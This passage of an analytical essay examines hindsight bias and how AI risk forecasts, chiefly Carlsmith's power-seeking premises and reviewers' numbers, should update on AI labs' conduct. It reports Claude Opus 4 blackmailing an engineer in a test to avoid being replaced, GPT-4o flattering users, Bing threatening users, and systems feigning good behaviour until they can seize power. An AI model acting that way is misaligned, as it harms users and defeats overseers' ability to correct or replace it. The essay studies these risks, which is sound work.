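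Fischhoff's other two experiments isolate that mistake. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not seen it. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher on average than students who had never seen an ending. He then asked 94 students to guess what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. The last result applies directly to the claim that any careful forecaster would have seen the labs' conduct coming, because whoever makes that claim knows the ending and is guessing what others could have known without it.

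### Misremembered forecasts

A direct test of memory needs a forecast and a later attempt by the same person to recall it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each, such as a meeting with Mao or a joint space programme with the Soviets. Later, without having warned the students, they asked them to recall those probabilities and then mark which events they thought had happened.

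For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% among those who waited two weeks and 84% among those who waited three to six months, though the samples were so small that the difference could just about be chance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly made the expected error of remembering too low a probability.

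Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the students' answers. By that estimate, students who had given an event a 40% chance typically remembered giving it about 69% if they thought it had happened, and about 32% if they thought it had not.

In the worked example from the previous section, the optimist gave racing a 40% chance and should raise their catastrophe estimate by 9 points on learning that labs race. If they remember having said 69%, they will think a rise of just under 5 points is enough. If their memory shifts only by the smaller average from Fischhoff's first experiment, they will remember 51% and raise the estimate by about 7 points. Both remembered figures are still below the cynic's actual 80%, but the larger error removes almost half of the increase the optimist should make.

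Of the events that students had originally given a 5% chance, 16% happened, as far as the students could tell. But when the students later recalled their forecasts, very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence uses the Nixon study to explain why its own analysts rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear", very surprised by events they follow.

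Making a forecast doesn't seem to protect one's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted, and their answers showed much the same bias. So it matters little whether someone thought hard about the labs in 2022 and settled on a number, unless they also wrote it down.

### How far to trust these experiments

Later research supports hindsight bias but suggests it is more modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it called small. That correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews found similar effects. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias*,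 which introduced many people worried about AI to the subject, makes the stronger claim that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was.

Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. News of a lab cutting its safety tests is both real and bad, so people's memories of what they expected from AI labs may be less distorted. But the distortion could also be greater, because people have had longer to forget. The students in the Nixon study had at most about eight months to forget their forecasts, while someone asked in 2025 about their expectations in 2022 has had three years.

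Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations in 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. A public register of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one more failure, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto also looked at depressive symptoms and reported the result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so this may well be the same study.

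It would therefore be unfair to assume that a particular person who says "I expected it" is misremembering, but that person can't check by introspection. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues had also found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Fischhoff concludes that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. Old documents are the best available help with that, as long as the reader asks the same questions of each one.

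### Four points for grading a prediction

A text from before 2023 shows that its author expected the labs' later conduct to the extent that it specifies the kind of conduct, how bad it would be, when it would happen, and how likely it was. An invented example that specifies all four is: "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2025 at least one of the three leading labs will give outside testers less than two weeks with a major new model."

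If a text doesn't specify the kind of conduct it predicts, almost any bad news will seem to fit. The other three points all affect how much a forecaster should revise their estimate, and the probability matters most because it is the only difference between the cynic and the optimist. The text also has to be a forecast, meaning that its author would have been wrong, or at least less right, if the labs had behaved well.

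### Warnings about a race

One early warning came from an AI lab, OpenAI, which published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

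OpenAI's charter precisely named the problem that the company's own testers complained of seven years later, which was too little time for precautions. But the company didn't say how little time would be too little, or when the race might start. The charter's one probability and its two-year period refer to another project's chance of building AGI, not the likelihood of a race.

The charter also supports either side of the dispute, depending on which half one remembers. Its worry gave readers reason to expect racing, but its promise also gave them reason to think that at least one lab would behave differently, so they could fairly be disappointed. The promise was hard to test, since OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and could always have said that no rival met the conditions. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that the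 company left the promise out of its new principles, which Altman set out that April in *Our principles* (2026).

The charter contains one real forecast of OpenAI's own behaviour, which is that the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published. The forecast specifies a kind of conduct and a direction, but no amount, date or probability. It also gives a respectable reason in advance, so a later drop in openness could count as confirming it even if the company's real motive was competition.

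The gloomiest text of the period is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, written in June 2022, before ChatGPT. In the fourth item, on competition, he argues that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argues, they would only delay this. He adds that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were already running some large research groups, such as Facebook AI Research.

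Near the end of the list, Yudkowsky writes that most organisations had no plan for dealing with the danger, and that few even realised a pretend plan would look better than none. He was describing 2022, but anyone who expected this to continue would have been surprised when Anthropic published the first safety framework fifteen months later. His complaints do not mention shorter testing windows or departing safety staff, and could hardly have mentioned a weakened framework, because no lab had a framework yet. He singled out Facebook's group for its attitude, whereas most of the disputed events took place at OpenAI, whose charter expressed a great deal of concern.

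Yudkowsky predicted the general kind of conduct well, and expected it to be very bad, but gave no dates. His near-certainty was about the outcome, and it rested mainly on technical arguments, for instance that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try and that methods which work on weak systems may fail on powerful ones. He thought having only one try would be a terrifying challenge even with unlimited time.

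This affects what someone with his views could have learned from the labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if labs race and 90% likely if they don't, and is 80% sure the labs will race. The pessimist's overall estimate is 94%, and learning for certain that the labs are racing raises it by one point. The pessimist can truthfully say that the labs' conduct hardly changed their mind, but mainly because they thought careful labs would probably fail too. Someone with the same two estimates who had been certain the labs wouldn't race would have moved only 5 points.

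Yudkowsky also gave general advice that sounds like a rule for accounting for bad news in advance. He wrote that young scientists start out optimistic, find that the problem is harder and society less eager than they had hoped, and end up as cynical veterans. With AI, he argued, the first big failure may kill everyone, so one should "update now to the view you will predictably update to later". The reasoning is sound if one can say what the later view will be. But a general policy of expecting disappointment fails on all four points, and someone who adopted it in 2022 could say afterwards that their estimate already included whatever bad news came.

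### Assumptions made for argument's sake

Some texts from 2022 mention racing even more explicitly, but as a premise. In July, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that the most straightforward way to build extremely powerful AI would probably lead to AI taking over. By "transformative AI" she meant systems that could change the world through an explosion in science and technology, and she thought such systems were plausible within 15 to 30 years. In her scenario, a fictional company called Magma uses human feedback to train a single model on many different tasks.

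*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* presents a scenario in which a company called Magma races, but its contents list labels "Racing forward" an "assumption" and places it under "Premises of the hypothetical situation". A writer may choose a premise because it is their best guess, because it keeps the story simple, or because they want to see what follows from a deliberately bad case. Cotra's conclusion was about what happens without specific countermeasures, so she would have had nothing to take back if every lab had been scrupulously careful from 2023 onwards.

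The premise is still some evidence of what she expected, though weak, since few people write ninety-minute essays about situations they think absurd. It suggests she thought racing was a real possibility. But it can't show whether she put the chance at 30% or 90%, which is the point in dispute.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adopted Cotra's scenario a month later in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022). He called his method "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if the key events happen very soon, or in a world otherwise much like today's. The aim is to get usable answers without first settling what the distant future will look like. Because a nearcast assumes present-day conditions, it can't be read as a forecast that labs would become more careless, or more careful, over the next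 three years.

Cotra's and Karnofsky's essays are also not independent evidence that people expected a race. Karnofsky wrote that his background assumptions corresponded to Cotra's arguments, and others then wrote replies using the same imaginary company. All of these essays trace back to one premise in one post, so someone who counted them separately could see a consensus that they don't establish.

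Public forecasting sites had almost no questions about the labs, as McCaslin and colleagues' count showed. Such questions would have been the natural place to record all four points, because forecasters have to give a number for a specific outcome by a specific deadline. The closest substitute is the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report gave for people deploying misaligned systems, though deployment is a later step than racing.

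| Text | Kind of conduct | Degree | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A race with too little time for precautions | Vague | None | None for a race |
| *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) | Many competing developers, some scornful of safety, most without a plan | Very bad | Only the gap between the leader and its rivals | Near-certainty about the outcome, none for conduct |
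| Cotra (July 2022) | Racing, as a premise | Set by the scenario | 15–30 years, for the technology | A premise needs none |
| Karnofsky (August 2022) | The same premise | Set by the scenario | "Very soon", as a premise | A premise needs none |

Every text in the table covers this kind of conduct in some form, and none gives a probability for it. People who say the community had been talking about racing for years are right. But the texts don't show how strongly anyone expected this conduct, so we can't tell from them how much anyone should have changed their estimate of catastrophic risk when it happened.

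### Whether plans reveal expectations

People's plans might reveal more than their statements, since planning takes time they could have spent on something else. Several plans from the period seem to depend on labs being careful. In Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, also from 2022, a hypothetical AI company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years to take special measures against misalignment before a competitor is likely to deploy transformative AI. A reply, *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, proposes a plan for Magma that involves coordination.

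Magma's situation is very different from the one the Financial Times described in April 2025, when testers had days to test a model. The comparison is not quite fair, because Karnofsky was imagining a lead over competitors at the most dangerous moment, and the newspaper was reporting on tests of an ordinary commercial model. Still, his analysis is most useful to a lab that would spend its lead on safety, so he presumably thought some lab might.

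Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this kind of choice was common. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he said the safety community appeared to have mistakenly put "too much focus on overly optimistic worlds". He thought it was reasonable to concentrate on desperate and reckless worlds, since much of the risk lies there.

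If safety researchers had assumed for years that labs would race, more of them would probably have worked on what to do about it. Greenblatt's remark is therefore some of the best evidence that many had not fully expected a race. But he was talking about where people put their effort, which can differ from what they believed. He was also looking back from 2025, when pessimistic scenarios had become easier to imagine, so his judgment is open to the same distortion as everyone else's.

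A researcher can expect labs to race and still have good reason to work on a project that only helps if they are careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher can spend a year on one of two projects. The first would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 points if labs are careful, but would be useless if they race. The second would reduce it by 0.3 points either way. A researcher who is 80% sure that labs will race should still choose the first, because a 20% chance of 2 points is an expected reduction of 0.4 points. The second becomes the better choice only if the researcher is more than 85% sure that labs will race.

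If someone wrote a plan, we can therefore reject their claim that they were always certain, but they could still have been very cynical. The cynic in the worked example, at 80%, could have spent 2022 writing advice for careful labs without being inconsistent. There is also little point in writing safety procedures for a company that one expects to ignore them.

The more someone gives up to make a decision, the stronger the evidence it provides of what they expected. OpenAI gave up almost nothing in 2018 by promising to help a hypothetical rival. An employee who takes a job at a lab because of its safety work gives up years of their career. Kokotajlo's statement that he joined OpenAI "with substantial hope" is a recollection, but it fits what he did, so it deserves more trust than a recollection with no matching action. Taking a job is still ambiguous evidence, because a person might join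 a company they expect to behave badly, hoping to improve it from inside.

### Later claims to have seen it coming

Carlsmith was right when he wrote in May 2023 that people worried about AI had long feared "race dynamics". OpenAI had named this kind of conduct in its 2018 charter, and Yudkowsky had named it in 2022. But Carlsmith didn't say how severe people thought the race would be, when they expected it, or how likely they thought it was. His remark is therefore not evidence that they had nothing left to learn in 2025.

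The LessWrong commenter who was unmoved by the May 2024 resignations made a stronger claim, that OpenAI's alignment researchers had already been powerless to change the company's direction. This claim specifies a kind of conduct and gives some idea of its degree, but the commenter offered no probability and no earlier forecast. Two of their reasons, the board fight and Superalignment's approach, dated from 2023, so the comment is decent evidence that they had lost hope before the resignations, but not that they had lost it before 2023.

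The commenter gave a good list of reasons, but such a list may not show real foresight. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had read an ending gave more reasons for their estimates than students who judged the events without knowing how they turned out. He suggests that knowing what happened may make it easier to know where to look for reasons. A person explaining in 2024 why OpenAI was bound to lose its safety staff can draw on all the evidence for that outcome and may never think of the evidence against it.

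According to Euronews, Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", an explanation that makes racing look natural. He was describing a cause and did not claim to have predicted anyone's behaviour. The remark would be a poor forecast, because "crazy things" covers nearly everything a lab might do, whereas OpenAI's 2018 charter was much more specific.

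Fischhoff notes that believing one knew something all along is flattering, but he is more concerned that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them see little reason to change the beliefs that misled them. He and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50%. That person may decide to prepare better for events that look 50% likely, and will still be surprised by the next one that looks 30% likely. A forecaster who wrongly remembers expecting the labs to race would likewise keep trusting overly favorable judgments about companies.

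### Forgetting that one expected it

People can also misremember in the other direction and feel shocked by something they had predicted. For events they believed had happened, about a quarter of the students in the Nixon study mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had. Some of this is probably ordinary forgetting, but a claim to have been surprised needs a written record as much as a claim to have known all along.

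Mood may influence which mistake a person makes. In the two experiments of *Hindsight bias in depression*, people imagined everyday situations that turned out well or badly. Those with more symptoms of depression judged the bad outcomes more foreseeable and remembered having expected worse. People with few symptoms did the reverse and rated bad outcomes as hardly foreseeable, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say ‘I Saw It Coming’*. Two people with identical expectations of the labs in 2022 might therefore give opposite accounts of those expectations in 2025 because one is gloomier. However, imagined everyday mishaps are very different from the conduct of AI companies, so the result may not carry over, and Seda and colleagues found no link between depressive symptoms and hindsight bias when they used Fischhoff's more neutral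 material.

A more ordinary way to forget an old expectation is to hold a more hopeful one in between. In 2022 the cynic from the worked example was 80% sure that labs would race, and put the chance of catastrophe at 22%. During 2023 Anthropic publishes a safety framework and OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment. Impressed, the cynic lowers the chance of racing to 50%, and should now put the chance of catastrophe at 17.5%. By 2025 the cynic is certain that labs are racing, and raises the chance of catastrophe to 25%.

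This person will remember the last two years as a severe disappointment, and they did have to raise their estimate by 7.5 points, but it is only 3 points higher than it was in 2022. They will call the labs' conduct major new evidence, while a fellow cynic who was never impressed by the promises of 2023 will say it was mostly expected, even though the two agreed with each other in 2022 and agree now.

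## Release of misaligned systems as a premise in earlier risk estimates

Most warnings from before 2023 gave no probability for bad conduct by labs. The main exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. A dozen reviewers responded, most with probabilities of their own. One step in the argument is that people will deploy misaligned systems anyway. Anyone who expected labs to be careless should have given this step a high probability, but Carlsmith never gave it a separate one.

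### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand what they could do with power over people. He worries that such a system would seek power nobody meant it to have, because power helps with almost any goal. He counts a system as misaligned in practice only if it would do this in situations it actually encounters once in use.

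Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building strategic systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
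| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

### Where release enters the argument

The third premise depends partly on who decides whether to release a system, because it refers to systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". If every lab refused to release anything of doubtful safety, unsafe systems would rarely be attractive to deploy, and the premise could be false however hard alignment was. Carlsmith gave the premise a 60% chance of being false, partly for this reason. He expected regulation, liability, public backlash and fear of personal harm to deter decision-makers, and ordinary testing to reveal many problems. The rest of his doubt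 was technical, since training might remove most power-seeking without much difficulty.

The fourth premise assumes the systems are released and adds that they cause more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that this premise is false, mainly because he hoped that smaller failures would come first and that people would respond to them. He also thought the systems might be too limited to do so much harm, and that companies would have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. But he expected the less responsible developers to release their systems first and put pressure on everyone else to follow.

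Carlsmith's forecast specifies a kind of conduct, a degree, a date and a probability, which no other text from the period does. But the probability combines several expectations, including how careful labs will be and how deceptive their systems will be. One person could reach 65% on the fourth premise by expecting reckless labs and fairly harmless systems, and another by expecting careful labs and very deceptive systems. They would learn very different amounts from the news that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

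### Why anyone would release such a system

Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that nobody would release misaligned systems. He pointed out that people would stop flying if engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, and that household robots that killed cats would not sell. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly. He therefore didn't expect companies to deliberately release systems that were obviously misbehaving and useless.

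He worried more about systems that are useful and seem well behaved. Developers may misjudge them, because no test covers every situation a system will meet. If release would further a system's goals, the system also has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Shorter testing makes such mistakes more likely, even at a company that would never knowingly release a dangerous system.

Other developers may suspect a problem with a system and release it anyway, because the profits could come long before the harm or because they expect to contain it. A company also keeps the profits while the whole world shares the risk, as with carbon emissions. The danger from many releases adds up, even if each one adds little.

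Competition makes this worse. A developer that would have spent more time on safety takes a risk to stay ahead, its rivals take risks to catch up, and the first developer then has a reason to take another risk. Carlsmith did not think this was inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market but have not abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

To show how strong the temptation to release a misaligned system could be, Carlsmith imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps work for food and entertainment, and would seize power if that got them more. They can also design vaccines, win elections and make a billion dollars. He thought people would find it harder and harder to leave the chimps in the laboratory, particularly during a pandemic or when a rival was already using them.

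Carlsmith doubted that learning from early failures would solve the problem. A developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also be better at hiding bad behaviour, so the warnings may stop while the danger remains. He thought it plausible that all reasonably cautious developers would eventually know that some existing systems were prone to seek power, and that others would use those systems anyway.

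### How far the premise can move the total

If the labs' conduct had convinced Carlsmith that the fourth premise was certain, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. That increase of less than 3 percentage points is smaller than the range of about 1% to 10% over which he said his estimate already varied, depending on his mood and what considerations he had in mind.

A larger change in the total requires changing the third premise's probability too. Raising it from 40% to 60%, and the fourth from 65% to 90%, gives a total of 10.7%. If both premises were certain, the total would be 19.8%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether anyone will build such systems by 2070 and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would lead to a permanent loss of control. Lab conduct provides little evidence about whether the systems will be built by then.

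Treating a premise as certain divides the total by the probability that premise was given before. For the fourth premise, this would raise the total by only a ninth for someone who had given it 90%, but multiply it by ten for someone who had given it 10%. The reviewers' numbers therefore show roughly how strongly each of them already expected the premise to hold.

### What the reviewers had priced in

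The table below applies this rule to some of the reviewers. The last two columns show products of each person's six probabilities, so they can differ from the overall estimate that person gave.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Product of all six | Product if premise 4 were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 90% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 44% | 48% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 30% | 33% |
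| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 80% | 10% | 2.3% | 23% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.00002% | 0.00007% |

Kokotajlo, who later joined OpenAI and left in 2024, gave an overall estimate of 65%. He doubted that civilisation would respond adequately and saw many ways that useful warnings might never come. Yet he also said that he joined OpenAI with substantial hope. A person can expect the world as a whole to respond badly and still think well of one company, so his high estimate for the fourth premise doesn't show that he expected what he later saw at OpenAI.

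*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) gives the most detailed expectations of bad conduct. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more. He thought Carlsmith was wrong to require that a system look attractive, since developers under pressure would talk themselves into releasing systems that looked bad. In one of his scenarios, a lab sees its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing. In another, a team releases a system it knows is unsafe because a government has already deployed a stolen copy more recklessly.

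A third scenario is much closer to what happened at OpenAI. Soares expected the people worried about misalignment to have "limited social capital inside the organization" and to be able to do little except watch and protest. The LessWrong commenter saw OpenAI's alignment researchers in much the same way in May 2024. But Soares was writing about the final period before catastrophe, and did not give a separate probability for this scenario.

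Carlsmith found the case of the stolen copy easy to imagine, but he thought the head of a lab who saw an AI planning to kill everyone would do far more than order retraining. He and Soares also disagreed about how people would respond to warnings. Soares pointed to COVID-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bet that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but answered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power.

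Eli Lifland, a forecaster, gave the same numbers as Kokotajlo for both premises, largely because so many developers would have to behave well. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith had treated release decisions too much like rational calculations and paid too little attention to bias. He also wanted a separate premise for the response to warnings, which would have made his expectations much easier to check against later events.

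Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the second, third and fourth premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith, but his total was a tenth as large. He expected AI to take longer, thought people could correct its failures fairly easily, and suspected that the values of uncorrected systems might be only slightly wrong. Even if he became certain of the third and fourth premises, his total would reach only 2%. Ben Garfinkel gave the third premise a low probability because he thought developers might easily select for systems that don't seek power. David Thorstad doubted most of the argument, so no news about labs could have changed his total much.

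The labs' conduct could change the anonymous reviewer's estimate the most. This reviewer thought unsafe systems would probably be easier to build than safe ones, but gave the fourth premise a probability of only 10% because they were optimistic that people would heed warnings and correct mistakes. If the labs' conduct removed that optimism, the reviewer's overall estimate could rise to as much as 23%.

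These comparisons are rough. Open Philanthropy told reviewers in its *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the claims were imprecise, and asked only for a loose sense of their views. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had reached 3% using Carlsmith's premises, then decided he had underestimated the fourth premise and moved to about 4%. He raised his estimate by about a third on reflection, without any news about labs.

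#### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, who first answered individually and later debated as a team. Their final medians, from May 2023, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They put the overall risk at 1%, although multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2%.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the third premise and much more optimistic about the fourth. The two forecasts are still close for the first four premises combined, at about 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. They differ much more on whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance and Carlsmith 40%. The superforecasters thus expected careless release to cause mostly expensive accidents, and even if the fourth premise were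 certain, the product of their probabilities for all the premises would rise to just 0.8%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. He said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk lower than he did. But he acknowledged that he had not forecast the superforecasters' answers, and that if higher numbers would have worried him more, lower ones should worry him somewhat less.

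### Objections to multiplying

Soares thought Carlsmith's method was biased towards low answers. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of something like 50%. Six such steps produce a total of about 1.6%, and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these totals, and Soares suspected that it depended largely on the number of steps.

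He also argued that people judge the later steps of an argument without properly imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If the first few surprising steps have happened, whoever proposed the argument probably understood something, so the later steps should become much more likely. Evidence that labs are reckless, for example, bears on whether they will find unsafe systems attractive, whether they will respond to small failures, and whether anyone will stop a large one. If the third premise rises to 60%, the fourth to 90% and the fifth to 60%, Carlsmith's total becomes 16%, compared with 7.9% when only the fourth changes.

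Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many steps. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should get a very low probability. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needed about three separate claims: that the technology arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. In an appendix, he had put the argument in three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. This shorter version did not produce the higher total that Soares's objection would suggest. But Carlsmith had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so the comparison is a weak test of the objection.

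Lifland's objection has more to do with the labs. He compared the problem to a board game, in which players think about what position would let them win. Humanity wins only by reaching a state in which no developer releases a system that takes over, and estimating the risk from one particular system makes this look too easy. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. With twenty developers, it is 88%.

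Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought a full account of how humanity could win was far beyond his subject. If Lifland is right, the conduct of the most careless capable developer matters more than the average developer's, and good behaviour at one lab is only modestly reassuring.

### Carlsmith's revision

By May 2022, before any of the disputed events, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he said he raised it because his original numbers had understated the danger of strategic systems, not because labs had behaved badly.

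Raising the probability of the third premise to 60% and the fourth to 90% would have given him roughly the new estimate. Readers who saw only the two totals could easily conclude that he had lost faith in the labs. They could make the same mistake about anyone whose estimate rose after 2022, unless that person also said which step of the argument had changed.

### What companies released

Several companies have since released models that misbehaved. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. In a post about the first week, Microsoft said sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers in a tone it hadn't intended. It then limited conversations to five turns and kept the chatbot online. Carlsmith wrote that Bing had shown deception, manipulation and blackmail, though not of the kind that worried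 him most.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is closer to what he had described. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By the company's account, some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update, began withdrawing it three days later, and said that releasing it had been the wrong call.

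When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a document describing its tests of the model. In one test, the model worked for an invented company and learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic knew about this behaviour but judged the model safe enough to release, reporting that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to provoke, though more common than in its earlier models.

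These cases support part of the deployment premise. Companies release systems with known or detectable faults, and they can give users' approval more weight than testers' doubts. Soares's claim that a system needn't look very good to be released also seems more plausible than it did in 2021.

The releases of Bing and GPT-4o are much weaker evidence about whether companies would release dangerous systems. A rude or flattering chatbot can do real harm, but it can't take over the world, and its developer can withdraw it within days. Releasing a weak model also reveals faults that tests miss, while limiting the harm they can do. A company could sensibly accept that tradeoff now and refuse it for a system that might kill its own staff. The faults in Bing and GPT-4o were also visible to ordinary users, while Carlsmith was most worried about systems that would behave well until they had a chance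 to seize power.

A careful company might therefore have done much the same. Suppose a company willing to release dangerous systems would release a weak, faulty one 90% of the time, and an unwilling company would still release it 60% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If Carlsmith's fourth premise were entirely about willingness to release, one such case would raise its probability from 65% to about 74%, and his overall risk estimate from 5.1% to 5.8%. Later cases would add less if they resulted from the same commercial pressures. It would be stronger evidence if a company found signs of deliberate power-seeking in a highly capable model, had no reliable way to remove it, and released the model anyway.

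## Conduct that was more careful than pessimists expected

Conservation of expected evidence applies to good news as well as bad. On several occasions in 2023 and 2024, labs were more careful than pessimists had expected. A forecaster who says their estimate already accounted for the bad conduct of those years should be able to say how much the good conduct reassured them.

### What the labs promised and did

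In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, its responsible scaling policy (RSP), which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

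By the end of 2024, the three best-known labs all had something that looked like the plan Yudkowsky had said most organisations lacked. To that extent, he had clearly been too pessimistic. It was still unknown whether the labs' plans had substance, because no lab had yet reported a model dangerous enough to make it stop.

OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team in July 2023 was more concrete, since it committed a scarce resource, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to work out how to make AI much smarter than people follow human intent. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then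 scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. They admitted that existing methods rely on people being able to supervise the AI, and so would fail on systems far smarter than their supervisors.

People at OpenAI who worried about misalignment gained the chief scientist's support and a promise of a fifth of the company's chips. This didn't fit Soares's expectation that such people would have little standing inside their organisations. But by the end of 2024 their team no longer existed, and half a dozen people familiar with its work had told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised share of chips.

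From the start, the promise was weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. The promise also covered four years without specifying how much would come in each.

Outside testing began before most of the formal promises. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let the group now called METR check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release. By the end of 2024, British and American government institutes had done pre-release tests on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This was more openness than people would have expected if they had imagined labs building powerful AI in secret and showing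 it to nobody until it was too late.

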